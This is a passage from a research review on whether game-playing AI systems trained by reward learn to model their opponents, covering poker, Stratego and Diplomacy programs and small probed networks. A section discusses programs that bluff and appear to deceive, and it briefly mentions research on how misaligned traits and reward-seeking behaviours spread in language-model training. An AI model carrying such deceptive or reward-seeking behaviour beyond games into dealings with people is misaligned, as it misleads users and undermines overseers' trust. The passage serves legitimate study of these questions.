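where $x$ is the first behaviour's share of play, $\Delta$ is how much more it earns on average, and $k$ is a constant. A behaviour that starts at one play in a thousand takes about twice as long to reach half of all play as one that starts at 3 percent, and a behaviour that never occurs can't grow at all.

A similar equation works for large language models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) fitted the constant to a single training run and used it to predict how much each component of the reward would rise. Across 318 runs, these predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. But those runs involved visible behaviours, and an internal computation such as keeping count of heads spreads only through the behaviour it produces.

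### Memory networks that learned to infer

Training one network on many tasks so that it learns to adapt to new ones is a form of meta-learning, and each opponent type in the example is one such task. Ortega and colleagues argue that if such a network reaches the best possible performance, its memory must hold everything about the past that matters for the task. They illustrated this with a network of 20 memory cells that predicted tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. In theory, the best predictor counts heads and tails separately and gives the next head a probability of (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). The possible pairs of counts form a grid, in which a head followed by a tail leads to the same point as a tail followed by a head. Plotted in two dimensions, the trained network's memory states formed a very similar grid.

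That network learned from its prediction errors, which provide much more information than wins and losses do. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and on four bandit tasks, in which the only training signal was reward. In the bandit tasks, the agent chose repeatedly between two slot machines whose payouts it had to discover. An opponent with a fixed habit is much like a slot machine, so the result applies fairly directly to the heads-and-tails game. Bandits are harder in one respect, because the agent learns about a machine only by playing it. The best policy sometimes gives up reward for information, as a poker player might call a bet partly to see the opponent's card.

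The trained networks played almost exactly as well as a player who applied Bayes' rule perfectly. Networks that started from different random settings behaved differently early in training and then converged on the same solution.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the memories of the two kinds of player. They trained a separate network to translate one player's memory into the other's, and checked whether the translated memory still produced the right output. Translating from the trained network to the Bayesian player worked very well. Translating in the other direction was less accurate, probably because the trained network also stored details it didn't need, such as the order in which heads and tails had appeared.

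On the bandit tasks, however, the translator often matched the memories of untrained networks to the Bayesian player's about as closely as it matched those of trained networks. The researchers suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own memory state, from which a flexible enough translator can recover whatever the history contained. If a probe can find the opponent's type before training, finding it afterwards is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to model the opponent. The study's better evidence is that the trained networks used the information to play well.

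*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) likewise describes a recurrent policy as "implicitly constructing belief", but points out that an ordinary memory state leaves it unclear where the network represents its uncertainty. It proposes a memory with separate parts for an estimate and its uncertainty. As in the work on probes, "belief" here means the agent's own estimate of something hidden, which is a model of the opponent's beliefs only if the hidden thing is what the opponent believes.

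### Opponents who are learning too

That happens when the opponent is itself a learner. Suppose that, much like 0-ToM, the simplest of the hide-and-seek learners, it keeps an estimate $e$ of how likely the player is to choose heads. After each round it updates

$$e_t = e_{t-1} + \alpha_t\,(a_t - e_{t-1})$$

where $a_t$ is 1 if the player chose heads and 0 if it chose tails. The opponent plays tails when $e$ is above one half, heads when it is below, and either at random when it is exactly one half. The player wants to match, so its best reply is tails in the first case and heads in the second. What it needs to know is the opponent's estimate of the player, a second-order belief if the player represents it.

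The size of $\alpha$ determines how far the opponent looks back. Suppose half of the opponents count every round ($\alpha_t = 1/t$) and half remember only the last one ($\alpha_t = 1$), and the player has chosen heads three times and then tails. An opponent that counts every round puts the chance of heads at 3/4 and plays tails. One that remembers only the last round expects another tail and plays heads. Both kinds have expected the same thing until now, so the player cannot tell them apart by their earlier moves and can only guess. If the opponent now plays tails, the player can conclude that it counts every round. From then on, the player can calculate the opponent's estimate from its own past choices and reply accordingly.

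The same formula covers this case if $\theta$ includes the opponent's learning rule and starting estimate, since the chance of each move can depend on everything that has happened so far. But nothing in the coin and bandit experiments learned about the agent. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) comes somewhat closer by studying data sources that change over time, but it doesn't go as far as an opponent that changes in response to the player. The argument that a network would learn to track the opponent's estimate therefore rests on theory rather than on these results.

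### What can block the process

An agent trained against one fixed opponent doesn't need to infer anything. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about mazes. Training on many mazes teaches an agent how to explore, whereas with only one it just learns the way through. In the original heads-and-tails game, always playing heads against a heads-heavy opponent earns the full 0.6 a round, so memory adds nothing. A lopsided pool of opponents has a milder version of the same effect. If 90 percent of them are heads-heavy, always playing heads earns 0.48 a round, and a single tail at the start isn't enough evidence to justify switching.

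Self-play doesn't necessarily supply the missing variety of opponents. If the copies of the agent settle into choosing heads or tails at random, as equilibrium play requires in this game, their past moves no longer help the agent choose a better reply. The pool of opponents also changes as the copies learn, whereas the standard theory assumes a fixed distribution of tasks.

Some recent work on language models bears indirectly on how much variety helps. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to compare reasoning about how to obtain reward, which is useful in every task, with behaviours that earn high reward without it. In the model, more diverse training makes the reasoning about reward more likely to become dominant, even when it is rare at the start. By analogy, a varied pool of opponents should favour inference about them over habits that suit only one. Apollo Research's *Toward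 a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework was built to explain how misaligned traits spread, but it could presumably be applied to opponent modelling too.

Even a varied pool may not produce such a model if a simpler rule earns the same reward. In a three-round game against the original two types, copying the opponent's last move earns exactly as much as tracking the probabilities. Over ten rounds, copying earns 3.24 points on average and tracking earns 4.43, so an agent that copies can still gain from a better memory, but less than it gained by starting to copy.

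The learning opponents can be beaten even more simply, by alternating heads and tails. Alternating wins every round after the first against the opponent that remembers only the last round. Against the opponent that counts every round, it wins half the rounds for certain and breaks even on the rest, which is the highest average any strategy can achieve. The player can therefore get the best possible result against both without looking at their moves. The hidden estimate matters after three heads and a tail, but a player that alternates from the start never reaches that position.

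Designers could close this loophole by giving opponents different starting estimates. Suppose an opponent that counts every round starts as if it had already seen the player choose heads three more times than tails. Alternating against it would only break even, while choosing tails three times in a row would win three rounds. The player would have to infer the starting estimate from the opponent's moves. But a player using win-stay, lose-shift would still get part of the gain, so the extra reward for modelling beliefs could be small.

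Outcome reward also makes learning harder because the agent gets only one number at the end of the game, from which it must learn which decisions helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Suppose an agent plays 101 rounds against the original two types and receives +1 at the end for matching in most rounds and −1 otherwise. An untrained agent chooses at random, so any single round decides the result only if the other 100 split evenly, which happens about 8 percent of the time. After two heads, choosing heads rather than tails raises the chance of a match in that round by 53 percentage points, but it raises the chance of winning the game by only about 4. To detect that difference, the agent would need roughly 200 times as many games as it would if every round had its own score.

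Learning algorithms can reduce the problem by estimating the final score as the game goes on. In one method that Ortega and colleagues describe, the network predicts the total future reward $q_t$ for each action, and training reduces the error

$$\left(r_t + q_{t+1}(a_{t+1}) - q_t(a_t)\right)^2$$

Training then adjusts each prediction to match the next one, so information about the result passes back to earlier moves. Tracking the opponent's type makes the predictions more accurate, so training favours the same memory in a second way. Early in training, though, the predictions are poor and therefore provide poor feedback.

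The theory also assumes that training finds the best solution, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". Training may stall at a rule that is good but not the best, or the network may have too little memory. In the worst case, when no two histories are interchangeable, the number of histories the network has to tell apart grows exponentially with the length of the game.

In *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, Aru and Vicente (2018) thought that competition for reward could produce some understanding of other minds, but doubted that larger networks alone would reach the human level. They point out that infants are born with a tendency to attend to faces and speech, which directs their learning towards other people. In the replicator equation, a bias like this would raise the starting share of behaviour that responds to others.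 Aru and Vicente had in mind networks that start with almost no such bias. A language model has already learned about what people think and want from a great deal of text, so reward for winning may only need to strengthen an existing ability.

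## What did the strongest poker, Stratego and Diplomacy programs learn from playing to win?

The programs that first beat top players at poker and Stratego learned strategies meant to work against any opponent, and had no model of the particular person they were playing. Some also estimated hidden cards or pieces, but used methods their designers had built in. The Diplomacy program Cicero did predict what individual players would do, but it needed human games to learn how.

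### Bluffing in Pluribus

In no-limit Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards and can bet any amount over four rounds, while five shared cards appear on the table. The program Libratus beat top professionals at the two-player version in 2017. Brown and Sandholm (2019) presented Pluribus, which beat professionals at the six-player version.

Both programs got their strategies from self-play, using forms of an algorithm called counterfactual regret minimization. Pluribus began by playing at random against copies of itself. After each practice hand, the algorithm went back over one player's decisions and worked out what every alternative would have earned. For each action $a$ it kept a running total, the action's regret:

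$$R_T(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ v_t(a) - v_t(\sigma_t) \right]$$

Here $v_t(a)$ is what the action would have earned on pass $t$, and $v_t(\sigma_t)$ is what the strategy used on that pass earned on average. The next version of the strategy played actions with higher regret more often.

Kuhn poker, the three-card game, shows how this produces bluffs. Suppose the first player checks every hand, always calls a bet with the king, and calls with the queen with probability $c$. The second player holds the jack. A bluff wins two chips if the queen folds and loses one chip if either card calls, so compared with checking it is worth

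$$\tfrac12(2-3c) - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12(1-3c)$$

While the first player calls with less than a third of its queens, bluffing pays, so the regret for bluffing grows and the second player bluffs more often. Calling with a queen then starts to pay, so the first player calls more, and bluffs begin to lose money. Averaged over training, the second player bluffs with a third of its jacks and the first player calls with a third of its queens. The algorithm compares only chips and never estimates what either player thinks.

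It can make these comparisons because it plays every seat and has access to every player's strategy during training. This gives it far more information than an agent gets from a win or loss alone.

During a match, Pluribus improved on its stored strategy by searching ahead. A player who bets big only with the best hand reveals that hand, so Pluribus first calculated how it would act with every hand it could be holding, then acted on the cards it had. The search also allowed for opponents who change their play, by letting each player continue with the stored strategy or with a version that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. These four options were the same for every opponent.

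Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13. It won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025, which Brown and Sandholm describe as a very high win rate. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.) The professionals kept the same aliases throughout, so they could study each other's habits and the program's. Pluribus had no information about who was playing and never adapted to its opponents. Its designers said that adapting risked exploitation and that existing methods needed too many hands to compete with humans outside small games.

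### ReBeL's beliefs about cards

ReBeL, a later program for two-player poker, works with explicit probabilities for the hidden cards. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with a simplified game in which each player gets one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a second version of the game, the players cannot see their own cards, but a referee can. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, and the referee chooses an action using the probabilities for the card the player actually holds. Everyone hears the announcement, so after the referee acts, they can all use Bayes' rule to update the probability that each player holds each card.

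The position then consists of the public actions and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. ReBeL learned through self-play how much such positions are worth. Its designers specified that it should track beliefs and how it should update them, so it did not have to discover either.

Half of these probabilities describe the program's own card as it would look to an ideal observer who knows the program's strategy. They are close to a second-order belief, and they can be far from the truth, which is why bluffs work. But a real opponent may believe something different. Suppose a program in Kuhn poker bets with every king and a third of its jacks. After a bet, the ideal observer gives the king a probability of 3/4. An opponent who thinks the program never bluffs would be certain it has the king, and one who thinks it bluffs with every jack would put the probability at 1/2. A program that calculates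 beliefs as ReBeL does would use 3/4 whichever opponent it faced.

In a real match, ReBeL doesn't know its opponent's strategy, so it cannot know the true probabilities for the opponent's cards. It runs the same search as in training, stops at a random step, and assumes that both players follow the strategies from that step. Brown and colleagues prove that this keeps its play close to equilibrium on average, provided its value estimates are accurate. The guarantee holds even if the opponent follows a different strategy, so ReBeL can play safely with a wrong model of its opponent.

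ReBeL played 7,500 hands against the professional Dong Kim and won by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard deviation of 69. Libratus had beaten four professionals by 147 thousandths per hand overall, but it beat Kim, who did best of the four, by only 29.

### DeepNash and what the opponent could know

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the other's Flag. Most pieces have a rank, up to 10 for the Marshal. When two pieces meet, both players see what they are, and the weaker one usually leaves the board. Bombs and the Flag never move. The opponent's pieces can be arranged in more than $10^{33}$ ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em, so a program cannot list a probability for each arrangement the way ReBeL does for poker hands.

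DeepMind's program DeepNash did without such a list. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained it entirely by self-play, with no search while learning and no explicit model of the opponent. The reward was the result of the game plus a small correction. Simple self-play tends to go round in circles in games like this, as each side keeps adjusting to the other's latest habit. To damp the cycle, the training adjusted the reward for each of the program's own actions to

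$$r'(a) = r - \eta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{reg}}(a)}$$

where $\pi(a)$ is how often the current policy picks the action, $\pi_{\text{reg}}(a)$ is how often a reference policy picks it, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. The opponent's actions brought a matching adjustment with the opposite sign. Once play settled, the resulting policy became the new reference and the process started again. The correction concerns how the two sides act and contains nothing about what either believes.

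However, the network's input included a good deal of information about what each side could know. One grid gave the probability that each enemy piece was of each type, based only on the rules and on which pieces were still unaccounted for. An enemy piece that has moved cannot be a Bomb or the Flag, so early in the game its probability of being the Marshal is 1/33, regardless of which pieces it has chased. A second grid gave the corresponding probabilities for DeepNash's own pieces, based on what the opponent could know. DeepNash therefore did not have to learn what the opponent had been able to see. The designers had supplied the equivalent of the hide-and-seek table's row on what the hider can see, which does not fully capture what the hider believes.

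DeepNash learned from outcome reward how valuable it is to keep its pieces hidden. In one Stratego game it had lost a 7 and an 8, but its remaining pieces were all still hidden, while several of the opponent's strongest pieces had been revealed. It estimated its chance of winning at about 70 percent, and it won.

DeepNash was less good at keeping its bluffs consistent. Apart from the grids, the network received only the last 40 moves, which sometimes left out important events. Before the matches against people, the team added a few handwritten rules. One assumed that a Marshal would attack a known General if nothing could recapture it. If a piece did not attack in that situation, the program ruled out the Marshal for that piece in the relevant grid. Perolat and colleagues observed that the rules helped mostly by tracking what the human knew about DeepNash's *own* pieces, which prevented some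 inconsistent bluffs.

The same rules made no significant difference when DeepNash played a copy of itself that lacked them. This is probably because the copy had the same gap in its memory and could not detect an inconsistent bluff. If so, self-play did little to train the program to avoid such bluffs.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website in April 2022 and reached third place in the site's all-time ranking. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that its opponents there were far below the top level, and adds that these players did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players it met.

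### Ataraxos and its belief network

Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, the first program to play Stratego better than the best humans. It won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses.

Like DeepNash, Ataraxos learned its moves by self-play, using the result of each game as the basic reward and a correction to keep learning stable. Its input included more of the game's history, such as which pieces had threatened, fled from or declined to attack others. The main addition was a separate belief network that estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces.

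The team trained this belief network after self-play training had finished. They generated games with the final policy and gave the network what one player could see at each position. The network predicted the hidden pieces one at a time. Its training raised the probability it gave to each piece's true identity and did not directly reward winning.

Ataraxos uses it to search before each move:

1. It draws a set of plausible arrangements of the enemy pieces from the belief network.
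2. It tries each legal move under each arrangement, with about 1,000 simulated continuations in total, and plays 40 moves ahead with its own move network in both seats.
3. It averages the estimated chances of winning and shifts its policy towards the better moves, without straying far from what the move network would have done.

In these simulations, the move network chooses the opponent's moves using only what the opponent could see, so it can fall into a trap that a fully informed player would avoid. But the simulated opponent still plays the way Ataraxos would, which may not be how the real opponent plays.

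The researchers tested what the belief network adds by replacing it with probabilities calculated as if the opponent had arranged and moved its pieces at random.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| Search with random-play probabilities | 2148 | 2108–2188 |
| Search with the belief network | 2218 | 2177–2266 |

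Removing the learned beliefs lowered the Elo rating by 70 points, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 60 percent. The last two intervals overlap slightly, but if the two estimates are independent, the difference is probably real and between 10 and 130 points. Elo is also a rough measure for Stratego, because good players randomize so much that the gap between them can look smaller than it is.

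The rating fell much further, to 1733, when the researchers let the search stray freely from the move network's choices. This was well below the rating of the move network alone. Even with good estimates of the hidden pieces, the search had started to exploit quirks of its simulated opponent that other opponents did not share.

Ataraxos can also beat top players without the belief network. In Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces a side, the move network alone won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, including Niemeijer, whom it beat 26 to 21 with 3 draws. With search and the belief network added, Ataraxos then beat him 31 to 14 with 5 draws, even though he'd had 50 games to study its style.

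The move network presumably makes some inferences of its own about hidden pieces. When the team trained the program with random starting arrangements instead of learned ones, it improved much less. Sokota and colleagues attribute this partly to the move network making bad assumptions about its opponents' pieces. They did only one such run and did not look inside the network, but the result fits the theory that reward for winning can teach an agent to infer hidden facts when these affect the best move.

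All of these are beliefs about pieces. The belief network estimates, for example, whether a hidden piece is a Bomb, assuming that the opponent plays like Ataraxos. It doesn't estimate whether Niemeijer thinks one of Ataraxos's pieces is a Bomb. The only explicit information about that is a set of input grids like DeepNash's, which show what an opponent could work out if the program had placed and moved its pieces at random.

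### Cicero and the limits of self-play

Equilibrium strategies lose their guarantee when there are more than two players, as in three-player Kuhn poker. Brown and Sandholm give another example, the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player chooses a point on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. Spacing themselves evenly is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to do it. If each player works out a different one, they probably won't end up evenly spaced. Pluribus won at six-player poker without the guarantee, perhaps because poker gives players little reason to coordinate.

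Diplomacy gives programs good reason to model their opponents' beliefs. Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program by self-play on a version without messages. Their method reached superhuman strength in a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, though, the program's play was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games, because it had learned conventions that only its copies shared.

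Meta's Diplomacy team described Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Human games supplied two things that self-play lacked. The first was a way to talk: a language model learned to write messages from about 40,000 games with dialogue. The second was an expectation of how people play. A model trained to imitate humans predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation, and Cicero's planner then assumed that each player $i$ maximizes

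$$u_i(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected score, $\tau_i$ is the human-like policy, and the second term is a penalty that grows as the player's policy $\pi_i$ departs from $\tau_i$. Cicero's penalty resembles the correction in DeepNash, but DeepNash's reference was its own earlier play rather than human behaviour.

Cicero connected its messages to its moves through "intents", which were sets of planned moves for the sender and receiver of a message. The researchers used a model to label messages in the human games with the moves the players probably had in mind, and trained the language model to write messages that matched a given intent. During a game, the planner chose intents that combined the moves Cicero currently planned to make with moves for the other player that would help Cicero and that the player was likely to accept. Cicero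 also estimated how some candidate messages would change what other players did, and dropped those that would hurt its position.

In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game. Of all these programs, it came closest to modelling individual opponents, because its predictions for each player changed with what that player wrote. But it predicted their moves rather than their beliefs. It considered a message's effect only on the current turn and did not model how its messages might build or damage trust over the rest of the game. Its language model learned by imitating people, so reward for winning did not teach it to write persuasive messages.

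### Does a bluff show an intention to deceive?

The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Perolat and colleagues quote, described bluffing as asking "what is the other man going to think I mean to do". DeepNash can appear to bluff in this way. In one game it chased an enemy 8 with an unidentified Scout, a piece of rank 2, as if the Scout were the Marshal. The opponent led the Scout towards a Spy, the one piece that can capture a Marshal by attacking it, and lost the Spy to the Scout. Perolat and colleagues caution that they use words such as "deception" and "bluffing" for convenience, to describe the moves as a human observer would naturally interpret them.

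A bluff like this works by giving someone a false belief, and training reinforced it because it worked. But the function of a behaviour can depend on beliefs that the agent itself doesn't represent. A harmless hoverfly, for example, benefits when birds mistake it for a wasp because of its stripes, and nobody thinks the fly intends to deceive them.

The fact that the programs play only to win does not show that they lack any intention to mislead, since a human bluffer usually plays for the chips too and cares about the false belief only as a means to them. The more useful difference is that a person who means to mislead someone has no reason to try once it is clear that the other player cannot be fooled. Pluribus would bluff just as often against a player who had called its last ten bluffs, because its strategy was fixed. DeepNash sometimes kept up a bluff that its own earlier moves had already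 given away, until its designers wrote rules against it.

Unlike the fly, Pluribus and ReBeL calculate how likely each of their possible hands is given their own strategy, which is what an ideal opponent would infer, and they use this to choose their bets. One could reasonably say that such a program plans to mislead a competent opponent. But people designed this calculation into the algorithm, and it is the same for every opponent. There would be better evidence that reward for winning had taught a program to model beliefs if its bluffing varied with what a particular opponent had seen or wrongly concluded, and no one had designed it to do so.

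### Looking inside such programs

Nobody seems to have searched any of these programs for a representation of the opponent's beliefs. Pluribus has no neural network to probe. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that the code for DeepNash no longer works. The code for Ataraxos is public, so researchers could still examine it.

The nearest result comes from *IRumAI* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for Indian rummy, which tested whether a trained policy network tracks the opponent's hidden hand. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity over 6,000 games against three other programs and trained a probe to predict the opponent's cards from it. The 13 cards the probe rated most likely included 47.2 percent of the opponent's hand, compared with 37.3 percent for card counting, which spreads probability evenly over all cards not known to be elsewhere.

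The network had therefore kept some information from the opponent's behaviour, such as which cards the opponent drew from the open pile and which it discarded. Part of the gain may come from simple memory, because a card the opponent picked up in full view is probably still in its hand. A stricter comparison would train a second probe on the raw game history.

*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) probed a transformer trained on poker for a hand's rank and its equity, or expected share of the pot. Like the rummy study, it looked for the model's own estimates, not the opponent's beliefs.

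Ataraxos would allow a more direct test. Its belief network, when run from the opponent's side of the board, can estimate what a player who reasons like Ataraxos would believe about Ataraxos's hidden pieces. Researchers could probe the move network for that estimate in positions where it differs from both the truth and the random-play figures in the input. If they found it, they could alter it and see whether the program's bluffs changed.

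## What do small networks trained in competitive games represent about their rivals?

Small networks are easier to examine than a program like Ataraxos, so researchers have trained them in simple contests and looked at what they represent. Such networks have learned from reward alone what a rival can see and which strategy it follows. The evidence on false beliefs is weaker because it comes from networks trained on correct answers rather than reward. Those networks did well against the kinds of mistaken rival seen in training but usually failed against other kinds.

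### What a rival can see

One of these contests copies an experiment on chimpanzees. In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (Hare, Call and colleagues, 2000), a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee competed for two pieces of food. The dominants got virtually all the food they could easily see and reach, but the subordinates often got a piece when only they could see it. A subordinate therefore does better to go for food that the dominant hasn't noticed.

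The subordinates might simply have avoided whichever piece the dominant was walking towards. To rule this out, Hare and colleagues gave some of them a small head start, so that they had to choose before the dominant entered. They still preferred the food that the dominant couldn't see.

A follow-up, *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001), tested whether subordinates also take account of what the dominant saw earlier. When the subordinate made its choice, the food was behind a barrier that hid it from the dominant. According to Hare (2006), subordinates were more likely to approach the food if the dominant hadn't seen where it went. That is closer to tracking a belief, because the dominant's current view can't explain the difference. The findings have been controversial. In *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation* (Braeuer,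 Call and Tomasello), subordinates again preferred the hidden food, but only in some layouts of the space where they competed.

Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turned the first experiment into a game on a small grid. The learning agent plays the subordinate. The dominant stands somewhere in a five-by-five area, facing one of four directions, and sees everything in the half of the grid in front of it. One piece of food appears in the same area. If the subordinate eats it, the reward is

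$$r = 1000\,(1-2v)$$

where $v$ is 1 if the dominant can see the food and 0 if it can't. Unseen food therefore earns +1000. Food in view earns −1000, which stands for the punishment that a dominant animal would probably inflict. Each step costs 0.1, and the game ends after 100 steps if the subordinate hasn't eaten.

The researchers trained four versions of the agent for 20 million steps each. Two versions saw the grid as a fixed map, and two saw it from their own position, so the view turned when they did. In each pair, one moved by compass directions and the other moved forward, backward, left or right. Only the version that saw the grid from its own position and moved forward, backward, left or right learned the task efficiently. When the researchers tested it on every starting position, it took the food in 93.38 percent of the trials where this was safe and avoided it in 99.3 percent of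 the unsafe ones. The worst version took the food in 32.59 percent of the safe trials.

The map view made it easier to learn what the dominant could see. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on that task alone, without any walking, it exceeded 90 percent accuracy after four passes through the data with the map view, but reached about 83 percent after twenty with the agent's own view. For walking, however, an agent that sees and moves relative to its own heading can use simple rules, such as moving forward when the food is straight ahead. An agent with a map first has to work out which way it is facing.

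Probes gave a similar result. In three of the four trained versions, a linear probe could reliably read from the network's activity whether the dominant saw the food. The probe's accuracy rose from the raw input to the middle layers, so the networks had computed some of this information themselves. Only one version played well, so at least two carried the information but did not play well.

The best agent learned from reward to work out another agent's line of sight, but it didn't need to model beliefs. The dominant agent never moved, learned or remembered anything, so it couldn't hold a belief that differed from the current state of the grid. With no barriers in the way, the best agent only had to check whether the food was in front of the dominant agent or behind it.

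Whenever the agent ate, it could also tell from the sign of the reward whether the dominant could see the food. Replacing the dominant with a lamp that lit half the grid and spoiled any food in its light would leave the game unchanged, so the agent didn't need to understand a mind to play it. In the real contest, by contrast, a subordinate that picks the wrong piece loses it because the dominant acts on what it has seen.

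In psychology, level 1 perspective taking means knowing *what* another person sees, and level 2 means also knowing *how* it looks to that person. Children and chimpanzees solve level 1 tasks without training on them. Labash and colleagues call their agents' skill "level 0" because the agents practised the same task for thousands of games. *Mind the Gap* (Aru, Labash and colleagues, 2022) argues that shortcuts can explain many of the findings on theory of mind in neural networks, because the tasks have been too narrow.

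### Which strategy a rival follows

In theory, an agent that meets many kinds of opponent should learn to infer which kind it is facing. Ostrow, Yang and Seo tested this in *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*, using matching pennies, a heads-or-tails game. Their recurrent network had 128 memory cells. After each round it received its own last choice and whether it had won, which was enough to work out the opponent's choice. The opponent changed every 150 rounds, and the network received no signal identifying it.

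The researchers wrote 503 opponents in eight classes. They used three of the classes, with 310 opponents, for training and kept the rest for testing.

| Opponent | How it chooses | In training? |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern player | Repeats a fixed sequence of up to six choices | Yes |
| Weighted player | Weighs the choices and results of the last few rounds | Yes |
| Bias seeker | Looks for habits in the network's recent choices and exploits them | Yes |
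| Second bias seeker | Does the same, but also looks at who won | No |
| Bandit | Favours one side, with new odds every 50 to 75 rounds | No |
| Mimic | Copies the network's choice from one to five rounds earlier | No |
| Value learners (two classes) | Keep a running estimate of what each choice earns | No |

The trained network adapted to a new opponent within about 20 rounds. It did better than an untrained network against all five unfamiliar opponent classes, and its results did not differ significantly from those of networks trained on a single class.

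The best reply to some of these opponents is very simple. If the opponent always follows win-stay, lose-shift, the player wins every round by switching sides each time. Suppose the player wants to match and both choose heads. The opponent has lost, so it switches to tails, and the player should too. If the opponent had chosen tails and won, it would stay on tails, and the player should still switch from heads to tails. When the researchers varied how often an opponent followed this rule, the network adjusted how often it repeated its own last choice, and its adjustments were optimal across the range it had trained on.

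A probe of the network's memory identified the type of opponent with 95 percent accuracy after 20 rounds and 100 percent after 50. *Neural Representations of Opponent Strategy Support the Adaptive Behavior of Recurrent Actor-Critics* (Ostrow, 2022), a conference abstract on the same line of work, reports 96 percent. The probe still worked after the network had played other opponents for 450 rounds, so each type of opponent put the network in much the same state whenever it returned. The abstract also reports that this representation and the network's ability to adapt emerged together during training.

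The bandit experiments showed that an untrained network can sometimes carry the same information by accident, so it matters whether the network uses it. Ostrow and colleagues tested this by shifting the network's memory from the region the probe associated with one opponent to the region for another. They shifted it only along directions that didn't feed directly into the network's choice of heads or tails, so any effect had to come through later processing. The reward fell to the level of random play, or almost random in the abstract's wording.

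This is good evidence that the network relied on that part of its memory, but a drop in reward could also mean that the shift put the memory into a state the network couldn't handle. The evidence would be stronger if the network had switched to the best reply for the opponent its memory was shifted towards.

The network represented its opponent's strategy. The abstract calls this "a basic ToM", but pattern players and mimics have no beliefs to represent. Some of the other opponents do have something like an expectation. A bias seeker, for example, predicts the network's next choice from its past choices, but the network's best strategy against it is to play at random, so the network gains nothing by tracking the prediction.

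The value learners are more promising. They act on their estimates of what each choice earns, so a player who can track those estimates can often predict their next choice. However, the network faced them only in testing, and the researchers didn't probe it for the estimates. Its memory states for one of the two classes of value learners were very similar to those for training opponents, so it may have treated these learners as a familiar strategy. More generally, 129 of the 193 unfamiliar opponents put the network into a state close to one it had learned for a particular training opponent. Another 42 seemed to require something new, and the network's states for these tended to lie at the edges of the range it had used in training.

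Networks may also learn about opponents from sources other than reward. The rummy network in *IRumAI*, whose activity revealed part of the opponent's hidden hand, was first trained to imitate 10,000 games between copies of a program that tracks its opponent's draws and discards. Its input also listed every card the opponent had taken from the open pile. A version trained without imitation eventually won about as often, but the study reports probe results only for the main network, so it is unclear how much of the card tracking came from reward.

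### What a rival wrongly believes

*Standoff*, a 2024 benchmark by Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, extended the chimpanzee contest to rivals with false beliefs. The player and its opponent face each other across five boxes. A large treat and a small treat go into the boxes one at a time and may then change places. The player sees all of this, but a wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view. Then each goes to a box. The opponent is closer, so it wins if they pick the same one. The opponent goes to the box where it last saw the best treat it knows about.

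The best choice for the player depends on what exactly the opponent believes:

| What the opponent believes | Where it goes | Best choice for the player |
|---|---|---|
| Knows where the large treat is | Large treat | Small treat |
| Has seen only the small treat, and knows where it is | Small treat | Large treat |
| Thinks the large treat is in a box that is now empty | Empty box | Large treat |
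| Has seen only the small treat, which has since swapped places with the large one | Large treat, by mistake | Small treat |

The shortcut of taking the large treat whenever the opponent hasn't seen it fails in the last row, because the opponent mistakenly believes that box holds the small treat and is heading for it. To get all four rows right, the player has to work out which box the opponent will choose, which depends on the opponent's false beliefs as well as on what it hasn't seen.

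The environment allows reinforcement learning, but this study used only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the correct answer. The network had a memory but no special parts for modelling minds. It received a sequence of five steps as input and had to choose the best of the five boxes. The researchers sorted the opponents into nine kinds by whether they had a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat. Varying the order of events and the boxes gave 47,040 trials.

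Networks that trained on all nine kinds of trial chose correctly at least 97 percent of the time. This score alone is not very informative, because a network that has seen every kind of trial may have learned a separate rule for each. The researchers therefore trained other networks only on the trials that had no opponent or a fully informed one. These networks did badly with every kind of opponent that had missed something.

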